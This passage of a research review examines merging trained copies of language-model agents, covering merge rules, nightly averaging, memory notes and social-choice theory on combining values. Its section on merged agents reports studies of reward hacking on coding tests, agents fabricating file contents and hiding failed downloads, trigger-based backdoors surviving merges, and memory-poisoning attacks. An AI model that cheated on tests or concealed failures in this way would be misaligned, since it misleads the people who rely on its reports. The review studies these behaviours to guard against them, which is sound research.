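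Plain averaging worked for web and document agents, which use similar tools, but the averaged model scored below all three of its source agents on the knowledge base. Pooled training was clearly better on the web, and RegMean++ on the knowledge base.

Yan and colleagues combine the three fields into one score, on which pooled training led RegMean++ by 71.1 to 67.5. It also led by 71.9 to 70.2 on a smaller model with 4 billion weights, while RegMean++ won by 70.2 to 67.3 when the large model's copies were adapters. They call this parity, which seems fair for RegMean++, though it was the best of 26 attempts. Other methods were much less dependable. The score of TSV, the approach behind the TSVM rule that did well on helpfulness and honesty, fell from 62.7 with full training to 12.2 with adapters. (RAM+ also did poorly, but Yan and colleagues describe it as a method that realigns the networks'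 units, which is not what Yuan and colleagues published.)

Merging had an advantage over pooled training outside the training fields. Pooled training lowered both mathematics and programming scores in all three settings, with drops of up to 7.9 points in mathematics and 12.8 in programming when adapters were used. RegMean++ scored higher than pooled training on both in every setting, and CAT Merging and DC-Merge improved both scores in every setting. Dilution may help here, because averaging applies only a third of each agent's changes and so keeps the merged model closer to the ancestor and its general abilities.

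How much computing time merging saves depends on whether the specialists' training is counted. Yan and colleagues put pooled training at about 1,960 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and most merges at under 20, but the second figure leaves out training the specialists. If training time is proportional to data, three specialists together take about as many GPU-hours as the pooled agent. Merging saves time when someone adds a fourth field of the same size, because pooled training from the start would take about 2,600 GPU-hours, against roughly 670 for one new specialist and a merge. Continuing to train the existing agent is no substitute. When Yan and colleagues trained one agent on the three fields in turn, its web accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.1% in the last stage.

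### Honesty and cheating in merged agents

All three agent-merging studies measure task success. Yuan and colleagues also tested how precisely the merged agents follow instructions, and Yan and colleagues had a language model label the agents' working habits, such as checking evidence or abandoning a dead end. The agent merged with RegMean++ stayed closer to the specialists' habits than the pooled agent did. Of these measures, the habit labels come closest to measuring a disposition, but they describe how an agent searches and don't cover whether it reports its findings honestly.

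No published study appears to have measured honesty, rule-breaking or reward-seeking in agents both before and after a merge. The closest work deals with other parts of the problem. For instance, *UMM-RM* (2025) averages components inside a reward model, not the agents themselves, to make the reward model harder to exploit.

The gap matters because success scores can conceal cheating. An agent that learns to pass a program's tests without solving the problem may score higher than an honest one, and a merge that preserves its score may also preserve the cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how strongly the training environment can affect how often a model cheats. Two models with different kinds of character training were tested on programming tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions. After ordinary training on code, the first cheated on 0.5% of the tasks and the second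 on 6.4%. After training that rewarded cheating, the rates were 52% and 13%.

A merging rule that better preserves what only one agent learned also better preserves that agent's bad habits. Suppose someone merged the copies that cheated 52% and 0.5% of the time. If effects on the log-odds simply add, an equal average would cheat about 7% of the time. But if the cheating depended on weights that only one copy had changed, RAM would pass those changes on at full strength, and the rate could stay near 52%.

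Two tests for such an experiment already exist. One is the set of conflicting programming tasks. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) provides the other, which measures how often an agent invents a file's contents after a failed download and does not report the failure. Running both tests on each specialist, the merged model and a jointly trained agent would show whether merging weakens cheating and fabrication as it does other behaviours.

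A developer might also remove the cheating before merging. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), training steers reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) into a separate adapter, which is left out of the deployed model. This reduced hacking more than any other method tested, and the model still improved at its intended task. A developer could in principle discard such an adapter from each copy before merging the task vectors, provided that training had caught the behaviour.

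## Sending out copies and taking back what they learned

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which copies to train and merge. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked what would happen if an AI system did this itself. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he imagined an AI that gains extra computing power and could use it either to become more capable or to create a copy of itself that learns about something else and reports back.

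Sutton did not know whether the original could reabsorb such a copy, or whether the copy would have changed too much. He also warned that "you can lose your mind this way", because information from outside could carry viruses or "hidden goals" and might take over a system that built it into its own thinking. He expects this kind of corruption to become a major security problem.

Sutton did not say how a copy would return what it had learned, and he considers today's language models a dead end, so merging weights is only one way to carry out his idea. The experiments below measure prediction error, task success and refusals. They provide a lot of evidence about whether a copy's skills can be reabsorbed, but very little about goals or values.

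### Sixteen copies in sixteen households

Suppose that sixteen copies of a household assistant start from a common ancestor. Each spends a year with a different family, training on what happens there, and then returns. Each copy's task vector can be written as

τᵢ = s + pᵢ,

where s is the shared part, which a year in any household would teach, and pᵢ is the private part, which only household i taught. The average of the sixteen task vectors is

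s + (p₁ + … + p₁₆)/16.

Averaging keeps the shared part whole and cuts each private part to a sixteenth. If the private parts are perpendicular to one another and each has length r, then

‖p₁ + … + p₁₆‖² = 16r²,

so their sum has length 4r and their average has length r/4. Most of that average is irrelevant to any one family. The first household's own lessons contribute a length of r/16, while the other fifteen households contribute √15 · r/16, nearly four times as much.

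Task arithmetic can restore the private parts with a larger multiplier λ, but this enlarges the shared part too.

| Multiplier | Shared part | Each private part | Combined length of private parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1/16 (average) | 1 × s | 1/16 | r/4 |
| λ = 1/4 | 4 × s | 1/4 | r |
| λ = 1 (full sum) | 16 × s | full strength | 4r |

No single multiplier keeps both the shared and the private changes at their original strength. In the full sum, the private changes together are four times as long as those in any one copy. Curvature effects grow with the square of the length, so they could be about sixteen times as large, and the merge may leave the region where effects add. The shared change, which becomes sixteen times as large, could do even more harm. When Sun and colleagues added personality vectors, instruction-following got worse once the coefficients summed to more than 2, and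 here they sum to 4 even at λ = 1/4. Rules such as TIES and RAM, which treat each weight separately, can keep private changes at full strength, but only where the households changed different weights.

The shared part may be small in each copy and still make up most of the average. If s is perpendicular to the private parts, the cosine between two copies' task vectors is ‖s‖²/(‖s‖² + r²). McClendon's two agents had a cosine of at most 0.10. At 0.10, the shared part makes up 10% of each task vector's squared length but 64% of the squared length of the average of sixteen such vectors.

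Averaging favours dispositions that all the households reinforced, good or bad. If every family rewarded flattery, the merged model would inherit the full change, but it would inherit only a sixteenth of the change if a single family insisted on honest criticism. A hidden goal in one copy would be diluted in the same way, so averaging gives some protection against the corruption Sutton described, but none against a bad habit common to all sixteen copies.

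The lessons that only one copy learned are also of two kinds. Some are useful only in one home, such as where the family keeps its medicines, while others would be useful everywhere. Sutton stresses in the interview that learning on the job is largely about the idiosyncrasies of one life, which nobody could teach in advance. The merged model can do without many of these, but the widely useful lessons are the reason to send copies out at all, and averaging shrinks both kinds equally.

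A sixteenth of a change in the weights can produce more or less than a sixteenth of the change in behaviour. Suppose the ancestor points out a user's mistakes 2% of the time, or log-odds of −4. If a year in one household adds 8 to the log-odds, that copy points out mistakes 98% of the time. A sixteenth of the change adds only 0.5, so the merged model does so 3% of the time. But if the year had added 64, a sixteenth would add 4, and the merged model would point out mistakes half the time. A copy with 8 added and a copy with 64 added would look almost the same on a test before the merge. Experiments have found both outcomes. A harmful trait held by one of two copies almost vanished in an equal merge, while behaviour tied to a trigger survived merging with several clean copies.

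### Averaging every night

If the copies merge often enough, they never get far apart. Some developers already train models this way to avoid having to connect all their computers with fast links. The best-known method comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*:

1. Send the current weights θ to every copy.
2. Let each copy train on its own data for H steps, which gives the weights θᵢ.
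3. Average the changes θᵢ − θ.
4. Update θ with this average, using momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.
5. Start again from the new θ.

Each round is a small merge of task vectors with a new common ancestor. With no momentum and a step size of 1, the merge is plain weight averaging, and a single round would be a model soup. The method closely resembles federated learning, which trains copies on data that stays on separate devices. According to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), an important difference is that each DiLoCo copy keeps the internal state of its optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) between rounds.

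Frequent merging works well because the damage from averaging is at most proportional to the square of the distance between the copies. If two copies drift apart at a steady rate for a year, they are 1/365 as far apart after one day, and the bound on the damage is 1/133,225 as large. Even if the damage from all 365 nightly merges added up, the total bound would be 1/365 of the bound for a single merge at the end of the year. In real training, copies don't move apart in a steady direction, so the advantage would be smaller, but each day's training can also repair some of the damage from the previous night's merge.

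Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with 150 million weights, measuring perplexity, an error score for predicting text where lower is better. Training eight copies on different kinds of web text and merging them every 500 steps gave a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training that combined the updates after every step gave 15.30 with the same amount of data and 500 times as much communication. Making the same number of updates one after another gave 14.72 but took eight times as long.

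Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Sixteen copies reached a perplexity of 14.91 when each trained on a different kind of text and 15.02 when the text was divided at random, so differences in their training text did no visible harm. The method also worked from random initial weights, because all the copies started from the same ones and merged before they drifted far. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites later work that extended the approach to models with up to 10 billion weights.

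Nightly averaging can also preserve lessons taught in only one household, which a single merge would dilute. Suppose one household teaches something every day, the other fifteen never touch on it, and that household's copy learns half of what is still missing each day. Averaging keeps a sixteenth of that progress, so the merged model learns 1/32 of what is still missing each day. It has learned half the lesson after 22 days and virtually all of it by the end of the year. If an event happens only once, the merged model keeps about 3% of its lesson.

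If households disagree, the merged model is a compromise weighted by the number of households on each side. Suppose a scale runs from −1 (very gentle) to 1 (very blunt), and one family trains its copy towards 1 while fifteen train theirs towards −1. If the training is equally strong, the merged model settles at (1 − 15)/16 = −0.875. Douillard and colleagues did not test such conflicts, since all their copies were trained for the same task, predicting text.

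The copies lose their separateness, since each household's assistant soon carries lessons from the other fifteen. A harmful lesson also reaches every household the next morning, though at reduced strength. Sixteen copies would send back 5,840 sets of changes a year, too many for anyone to test thoroughly before merging them. A developer could at least run a short test on the merged model each night and keep older versions to fall back on. The copies would also need a regular connection, because with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each, every copy would have to send and receive 16 gigabytes a night.

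### One merge after a year apart

The copies might instead stay separate for the whole year and be merged once. Douillard and colleagues call a single merge at the end of training suboptimal, but how much worse the result is depends on the merging rule.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained copies of three small Qwen 3.5 models on mathematics, code, instruction following, other languages, and safety. They found when each copy made the fewest errors on held-out data, then merged copies trained for between a quarter of that time and five times that time. Plain averaging worked best with copies that had stopped early, and its average accuracy was 14 to 23 points lower with copies trained for five times the ideal period. TIES worked best with copies trained beyond the ideal point.

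The loss barriers between the copies grew steadily with training time but stayed moderate. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest the barriers stayed moderate because they trained adapters, which limit how far a copy can move. They conclude that the main problem is noise from each copy's training, which TIES can filter out, not that the copies have become impossible to merge.

The safety results measure something closer to a disposition. Only one of the five copies had trained on safety data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the merged models refused, for different training times relative to the ideal.

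| Model and merging rule | 0.25× | 1× | 2× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, averaging | 24.0 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| 4B, TIES | 51.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| 4B, DARE with TIES | 50.0 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| 2B, averaging | 5.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 2B, TIES | 35.0 | 36.0 | 20.5 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| 2B, DARE with TIES | 34.0 | 37.5 | 36.0 | 40.5 | 45.5 |

With averaging, refusals almost disappeared at the longest training time, even though the safety copy's share stayed at one fifth. Presumably the changes from the other four copies had grown enough to outweigh it. Kozodoi and colleagues write that TIES retains more refusals when the copies train for longer. That is true of the largest model, but on the 2B model the refusal rate under TIES fell from 36.0% to 16.5%.

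In earlier work on the image model CLIP and the text model T5, Horoi and colleagues found that long training hurt TIES and DARE as well. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their larger models and less restrictive adapters. We can't infer much from either result about a year in a household. Kozodoi and colleagues trained their copies for longer by repeating the same 10,000 examples, which encourages memorisation, whereas a household produces new experience every day. New experience might cause less noise but move the weights further.

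The number of copies matters as well. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, merged up to nine specialists at a time, in models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Across more than 10,000 merges, the average loss for k specialists closely followed

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where b is a small correction. Most of the improvement came with the first five or six specialists.

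Their explanation uses the same split as the household example. To second order, the floor L∞ is the loss of the ancestor with only the shared part added. The term A/k comes from the copies' private parts. If each private part has length r and the loss has curvature h in those directions, then A = ½hr². With sixteen copies, the term is ½h(r/4)², which is the loss added by private changes with a combined length of r/4.

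In this theory, the parts unique to each copy are noise, and merging more copies helps by averaging them away. That makes sense for average loss, but average loss is the wrong measure for someone who wants the one discovery that a single copy made. Wang and colleagues also averaged over every possible choice of specialists. For example, only one of the nine single models had trained on algebra, while the merge of all nine included that specialist. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the growing chance of including the right specialist.

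In *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) examined how unevenly merging affects the copies. They merged 20, 50 and 100 copies of CLIP, each trained on a different image task. In each cell, the first figure is average accuracy in percent. The second is the percentage of the separate copies' accuracy that the merged model retains on the worst-affected fifth of tasks.

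| Model or merging rule | 20 copies | 50 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 65.6 / 33 | 53.2 / 13 | 48.1 / 12 |
| Separate copies | 93.7 / 100 | 92.2 / 100 | 89.8 / 100 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.3 / 44 | 58.8 / 18 | 51.6 / 14 |
| Mean of eleven rules | 82.7 / 68 | 70.3 / 39 | 61.4 / 25 |
| ReForge (best of the eleven) | 90.0 / 89 | 83.7 / 70 | 73.4 / 39 |

Task arithmetic kept 27% of the copies' average gain over the ancestor with 20 copies and 8% with 100. ReForge, which adjusts an existing merge to reproduce the copies' outputs more closely, kept 87% and 61%. So a good merging rule can preserve most of what about sixteen copies learned, at least for image classification. But an average score could hide heavier losses for the worst-affected fifth of sixteen households, or about three families.

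Li, Han and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the tasks that the first merge had damaged most. For each task, they counted the test images that the copy classified correctly but the merged model got wrong, then merged again with larger shares for the tasks with more such errors. With 20 copies, retention on the worst-affected tasks rose from 68% to 83% on average, but with 100 copies it rose only from 25% to 31%. The method needs test questions with known answers for every task, which would rarely exist for a household's lessons, particularly those about tone or judgement.

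A developer who merges only once has plenty of time to test all sixteen copies before combining them. But tests can miss behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and nobody can tell what a copy learned by inspecting its task vector directly. Merging takes very little computing compared with the year of training. Plain averaging is also easy to undo, because a developer who kept all sixteen copies and later found a problem in one could average the other fifteen.

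### Merging copies as they return

The copies may come back at different times. Their order need not affect a plain average, because if copy number t gets a share of 1/t when it joins, each of the sixteen copies ends up with a share of 1/16. But if the developer averages the current model equally with each new arrival, the last copy ends up with a share of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the first two only 1/32,768 each.

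Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, designed a method for merging agents that arrive one after another. At each stage, it has only the current merged model and the new copy. It gives every weight a gate g between 0 and 1 and calculates

θ_new = θ_old + g · (θ_copy − θ_old).

A gate of 0 keeps the old value, and a gate of 1 takes the new copy's. The method learns the gates by running a trial merge in the task environments. On the new task, it adjusts the gates so that the trial merge assigns probabilities to words and actions more like the new copy's. On earlier tasks, it adjusts them to keep the trial merge close to the current model, with a small limit on how far its behaviour may drift. It also slows changes in parts of the network where learning the new task would disturb an old one.

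Li, Xiong and colleagues merged four Qwen2.5-7B agents trained separately for online shopping, calling software tools, searching for answers, and household tasks in a simulated text world. The table shows the final success rates, in percent, when the agents arrived in four different orders. The household score is the mean of two tests, one in familiar rooms and one in unfamiliar rooms, and the overall average counts both tests.

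| Order of arrival | Shopping | Tools | Search | Household | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, each on its own task | 78.0 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 94.8 | – |
| Shopping, tools, search, household | 77.2 | 38.0 | 23.8 | 87.6 | 62.8 |
| Household, search, tools, shopping | 63.0 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 93.7 | 60.3 |
| Tools, shopping, household, search | 56.8 | 38.0 | 25.4 | 81.3 | 56.6 |
| Search, household, shopping, tools | 58.2 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 81.7 | 56.0 |

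The agent added first kept nearly all of its skill in every order, whereas repeated equal averaging favours the agent added last. Shopping success varied by 20.4 points depending on when the shopping agent was added. Merging all four agents at once gave an average of 19.8% with plain weight averaging and 41.1% with the best of the other merging rules.

Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that merge order mainly affects how well the model acquires a new skill, and that the model forgets little afterwards. But they measure forgetting only for the first agent in each order. When the shopping agent came second, success at shopping was 67.8% right after its merge and 56.8% at the end. When it came third, success fell from 65.6% to 58.2% after one more merge. With sixteen copies, many more merges would follow those in the middle.

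The longest sequence in the paper has five stages and adds an airline customer-service agent to a version of the method that uses fewer resources. The merged model reached 40.9% on the new task, compared with the specialist's 47.7%, and lost between 1.4 and 7.1 points on each of the earlier tests.

Merging in sequence lets a developer examine each copy before absorbing it, and stop if something goes wrong. Discarding the earlier copies, which are no longer needed, saves storage but makes it harder to trace a fault that appears later. BACAM also copies the newcomer's behaviour on its own task, whether or not that behaviour is honest. The limit on drift might help if a developer added prompts about honesty or refusals to the earlier tasks, because each merge would then have to leave those responses largely unchanged. Li, Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

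The method takes much more computation than ordinary merging and needs access to every earlier task environment. Li, Xiong and colleagues used eight graphics processors and three rounds of practice per merge, with 20 attempts at each task in every round. Cutting this to one attempt per task lowered the average from 62.8% to 44.0%. For sixteen households, the full schedule would take 8,100 attempts, most of them in homes that earlier copies had already left, and a family's year can't be restarted the way a simulated shop can.

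### Returning records for retraining

The developer could also collect a record of each copy's experience instead of its weights, then train one model on all sixteen records together. This avoids the problem of combining weights. For the search agents described earlier, joint training did about as well overall as the best merge.

Anything the copies did not record is lost. Retraining can also erase older abilities. Sutton points out in the interview with Patel that training a network on something new often interferes catastrophically with what it already knew. Pooling gives rare discoveries no special protection, because a lesson from one household is still a small part of the data. Training can, however, repeat that lesson until the model learns it.

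Unlike task vectors, records can be read before a model absorbs them, but there may be too much to read. If each copy recorded 50,000 words a day, sixteen copies would produce 292 million words in a year, which would take one person about ten years to read full-time at 250 words a minute. Developers would have to check samples or have another model read the records, and the families might object to either. Even reading every record would not rule out emergent misalignment.

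*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) lists three safeguards for training a model on its own experience: recording where each piece of experience came from, keeping earlier versions of the model so that developers can reverse a bad update, and blocking any update that makes the model less useful, more forgetful or easier to attack. Each update therefore requires testing and storage as well as training. Xu and colleagues also recommend confining updates to separate adapters, which developers can switch off.

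### Written lessons for an unchanged model

The copies could instead return short written lessons, which a central model looks up when it needs them, so no weights change. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested such a system on 97 simulated banking conversations, using a product made by their employer, The Memory Company. After each conversation, the agent wrote one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and stored it for later agents to search.

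The agent attempted every task four times. When the only feedback was whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large solved 1.6 times as many tasks with the memory as without it. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it solved 2.6 times as many. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%.

These results mostly show that an agent can reuse a written answer, because it later faced the same tasks it had just written about. Even with the corrections, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks at least once that it had never solved without the memory.

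Models can share written lessons even if they have no common ancestor. Mistral Large improved by 22.4 percentage points when given rules written by Claude, and Claude improved by 6.6 points when given Mistral's. A copy that had changed too much to merge could therefore still pass on what it had learned. But Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model did worse with another's notes than with none.

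Written notes leave out whatever the copy cannot put into words, and condensing them can lose more. In another study that Tablan and colleagues cite, summarising a model's working memory removed 60% of the facts and dropped limits on the model's behaviour without notice. The central model also has to find the right note at the right time. Xu and colleagues compare this to keeping a diary, which helps only if its owner consults it.

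They also derive a condition under which notes are less efficient than training. Suppose that a task involves k concepts and the model must handle every pair of them. If it gets a fraction a of unseen pairs right after reading some examples, then reaching an overall accuracy of q requires at least

((q − a)/(1 − a)) · k(k − 1)/2

stored examples. With 100 concepts, there are 4,950 pairs. If a = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the memory must hold 3,960 of them. A model that learns the underlying rule in its weights may need far fewer, because the number depends on how complex the rule is. But if the unchanged model can already work out 90% of unseen pairs from its notes, the bound drops to zero. Xu and colleagues have not tested the comparison on leading models with equal computing budgets.

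Notes are the easiest thing to inspect among what a copy can send back. A person can read a rule, limit it to one household or delete it, and the model's weights stay as they were when the developer last tested them. The system Tablan and colleagues used screens new notes automatically for malicious or low-quality content, but no person checked the notes in their experiment.

But notes can carry hidden instructions too, and a bad entry can affect every later conversation that retrieves it. Xu and colleagues cite an attack on agent memories that succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. They also show that if each of 16 copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of storing a harmful note on any given day, and nobody detects or removes such notes, the chance of at least one within a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁸⁴⁰, or 99.7%. Notes are easy to add because they need no training, but the model must do extra work to find,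 read and reason about them each time it uses them.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose combining notes with occasional training. Agents would store new experience in memory, where they can use it at once, and only rarely train the main model on what has accumulated. A memory that only grows becomes unwieldy, and compressing it may discard something important, while frequent changes to the weights cause forgetting. This is a design proposal, not an experimental result.

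For the sixteen households, this arrangement could reduce the dilution of discoveries made by only one copy. If one copy found a better way to calm an argument, it could write the method down for the other fifteen to try. If the method worked in most homes, all the copies would learn it, and averaging would preserve it. The developer would have had time to see how it worked before making it permanent. A disposition that a copy did not describe in its notes, whether a hidden goal or a useful habit of patience, would not spread this way.

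## What one coherent set of values would require

Merging sixteen assistants produces a single network, but a single network can still have conflicting preferences. It might put honesty before kindness in one conversation and kindness before honesty in the next. To call its values coherent, one would want at least the following:

1. Its preferences contain no cycles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it does not prefer C to A.
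2. Its ranking stays the same when only the wording or an irrelevant part of the context changes.
3. Its choices match the aims it states.

An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money through trades it wants to make. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it would pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up where it started with less money. If an agent's preferences have no cycles and it can compare every pair of outcomes, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use "coherent" in this narrower sense in *Utility Engineering*. Coherent values need not be good, since a model that consistently preferred harm would meet all the requirements.

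### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what a coherent compromise between several coherent agents must look like. He considered gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts, and assumed that:

1. each member of the group ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities;
2. the group as a whole also ranks gambles by some expected utility;
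3. if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

U = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + c.

The third condition means that the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities, so U = F(U₁, …, Uₙ) for some function F. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two, and the same is true of the group. F must therefore map midpoints to midpoints, which makes it a weighted sum. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

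A common objection concerns fairness. If only one of two people can have a kidney, and the weighted sum is the same whoever gets it, tossing a coin for it has no more value than simply giving it to one of them. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is better must reject the second condition.

The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Multiplying all of a copy's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but makes that copy count ten times as much in the sum, so the weights mean nothing until someone decides how to compare one copy's utilities with another's.

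### Averaging weights is not averaging utilities

Harsanyi's sum combines utilities, while a merge averages network weights, and the results can differ. As the example with two hidden units showed, averaging two networks that compute the same function can produce one that computes a different function. Merging two copies with identical utilities could therefore, in principle, produce a model with different utilities.

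For copies close to a common ancestor, the two kinds of averaging can give nearly the same result. Suppose a copy's log-odds of choosing x over y equal u(x) − u(y), the difference between the two options' utilities. A merge that averages the copies' log-odds then also averages these differences, but the more decisive copy counts for more. If one copy's log-odds are 6 (it chooses x 99.8% of the time) and the other's are −2 (12%), an equal merge has log-odds of 2 and chooses x 88% of the time. Training that merely makes a copy more decisive would give it more influence, although nobody chose to give it a larger weight.

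Other merging rules can produce a preference cycle from copies that have none. In a toy example, a network has one weight for each pairwise comparison of outcomes A, B and C, and the copies start from an ancestor that is indifferent among them. Each copy gives its favourite a utility of 2, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0. A positive entry in the table means the copy prefers the outcome named first.

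| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 (A, then B, then C) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Copy 2 (B, then C, then A) | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 3 (C, then A, then B) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TIES, keeping each copy's largest entry | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The average is indifferent between the three outcomes, which is a reasonable compromise. The TIES merge prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, which is a cycle, because trimming removed the small entries that made each copy's ranking consistent. A network that stored one score per outcome could not have such a cycle, because any three scores can be put in order. Whether a language model is more like that network or the one in this example is an empirical question.

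### When the copies hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Copies that have spent a year in different households probably won't. Suppose that copy 1 thinks an event E is 90% likely and values some act at +1 if E happens and −1 if it does not. Copy 2 thinks E is 10% likely and values the act at −1 if E happens and +1 if it does not. Their expected utilities are

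copy 1: 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8
copy 2: 0.1 · (−1) + 0.9 · 1 = 0.8.

Both copies favour the act. An agent with the average of their beliefs and utilities thinks E is 50% likely and values the act at 0 whether or not E holds, so its expected utility from the act is 0. It would therefore choose a guaranteed utility of 0.1 over the act, although both copies would prefer the act.

Unequal shares do not solve the problem. If copy 1 has a share v in the merged beliefs and w in the merged utilities, the merged agent expects

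0.8 · (2v − 1) · (2w − 1).

This reaches 0.8 only if both shares are 1 or both are 0, meaning one copy supplies all the beliefs and utilities. If copy 1 supplies a quarter of the beliefs and three quarters of the utilities, the result is −0.2, and the merged agent rejects an act that both copies would choose.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that this is a general problem. Roughly, if a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its utilities only from their utilities, it cannot always respect their unanimous preferences unless one member dictates the result. In 1995, Philippe Mongin dropped the requirement that beliefs and utilities be combined separately. He assumed only that the group, like its members, has one set of probabilities and one set of utilities that do not depend on which events occur. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, the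 group still can respect unanimous preferences only by making one member a dictator, and it cannot meet a stronger version of the unanimity requirement at all.

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that unanimity matters here. The copies agree about the act only because they disagree about both the facts and the values. Mongin later called this spurious unanimity. Whatever happens, one copy gains 1 and the other loses 1, so the act is a bet between them. An agent that cares equally about both copies has no obvious reason to take the bet.

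Copies of one ancestor started with the same beliefs, which strangers may not have done, so much of their disagreement should come from having seen different evidence, which they could pool. If the ancestor assigned E a probability of 50%, and the copies' evidence is independent, multiplying their odds gives 9/1 · 1/9 = 1, or 50%. The act's expected value is then 0 for each copy, and the conflict with the merged agent disappears.

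Averaging beliefs gives the right answer in this case only by luck. If independent evidence had moved both copies from 50% to 80%, the combined odds would be 4 · 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the average would still be 80%. Training on the copies' pooled records could in principle combine the evidence properly, but the arithmetic of merging doesn't ensure that it will.

### Letting influence follow accuracy

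If a disagreement persists after the parties have heard each other out, one can also give up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how a machine should act for two owners with different beliefs and values. He looks for a Pareto optimal policy, one on the Pareto front, with each owner judging by their own beliefs. Such a policy must choose its actions to maximise

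w₁ · P₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂ · E₂[U₂].

Here E₁[U₁] is owner 1's expected utility under owner 1's beliefs, and P₁ is the probability owner 1 assigned in advance to what the machine has observed, given its actions. The owner who predicted these observations better therefore gains influence. If the owners have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

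Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the whole cake goes to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3. Critch proves that no policy with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value this high.

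Applied to the two copies, the rule gives the act a value of ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.8, the same value each copy gives it. Mongin's result doesn't apply to the rule because the machine's values depend on what turns out to be true. In effect, each copy's values count only if that copy is right about the world. Critch notes that tying values to facts like this is often considered a mistake.

The shift in influence can also be drastic. After copy 1 has assigned a 90% probability to each of three observations and copy 2 has assigned 10%, copy 1 has 729 times the influence of copy 2. A copy that was good at predicting its household's electricity use could therefore determine how the merged model treats people. Both copies would have accepted this in advance, but only because each expected to gain influence.

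Critch does not settle the starting weights, since serving one owner and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal. He assumes the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He leaves the exchange of information between them as an open problem, but that exchange is the main issue for returning copies. He also warns that his framework, which separates the machine from its environment, is unsuitable when the machine may be copied. An ordinary merge could not follow his rule because its mixing weights are fixed before the merged model observes anything.

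### Measuring coherence in language models

Mazeika and colleagues tested for coherence by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ², so that

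P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

Larger models had fewer cycles, and the largest had them in under 1% of sampled triples. Random answers would give 25%, because two of the eight ways to answer three such questions form a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When the models answered open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

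These results all come from behavioural tests, and whether such tests reveal values is disputed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found very few cycles, but all except one of the open-weight models it tested tended to favour whichever option came first. Asking in both orders corrects for this on average, but it makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent when it is inconsistent. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested the effect of wording more directly, by naming the values behind each option in everyday dilemmas and checking whether the models still made the same choice. Alignment training generally made the models more consistent, though not all of them.

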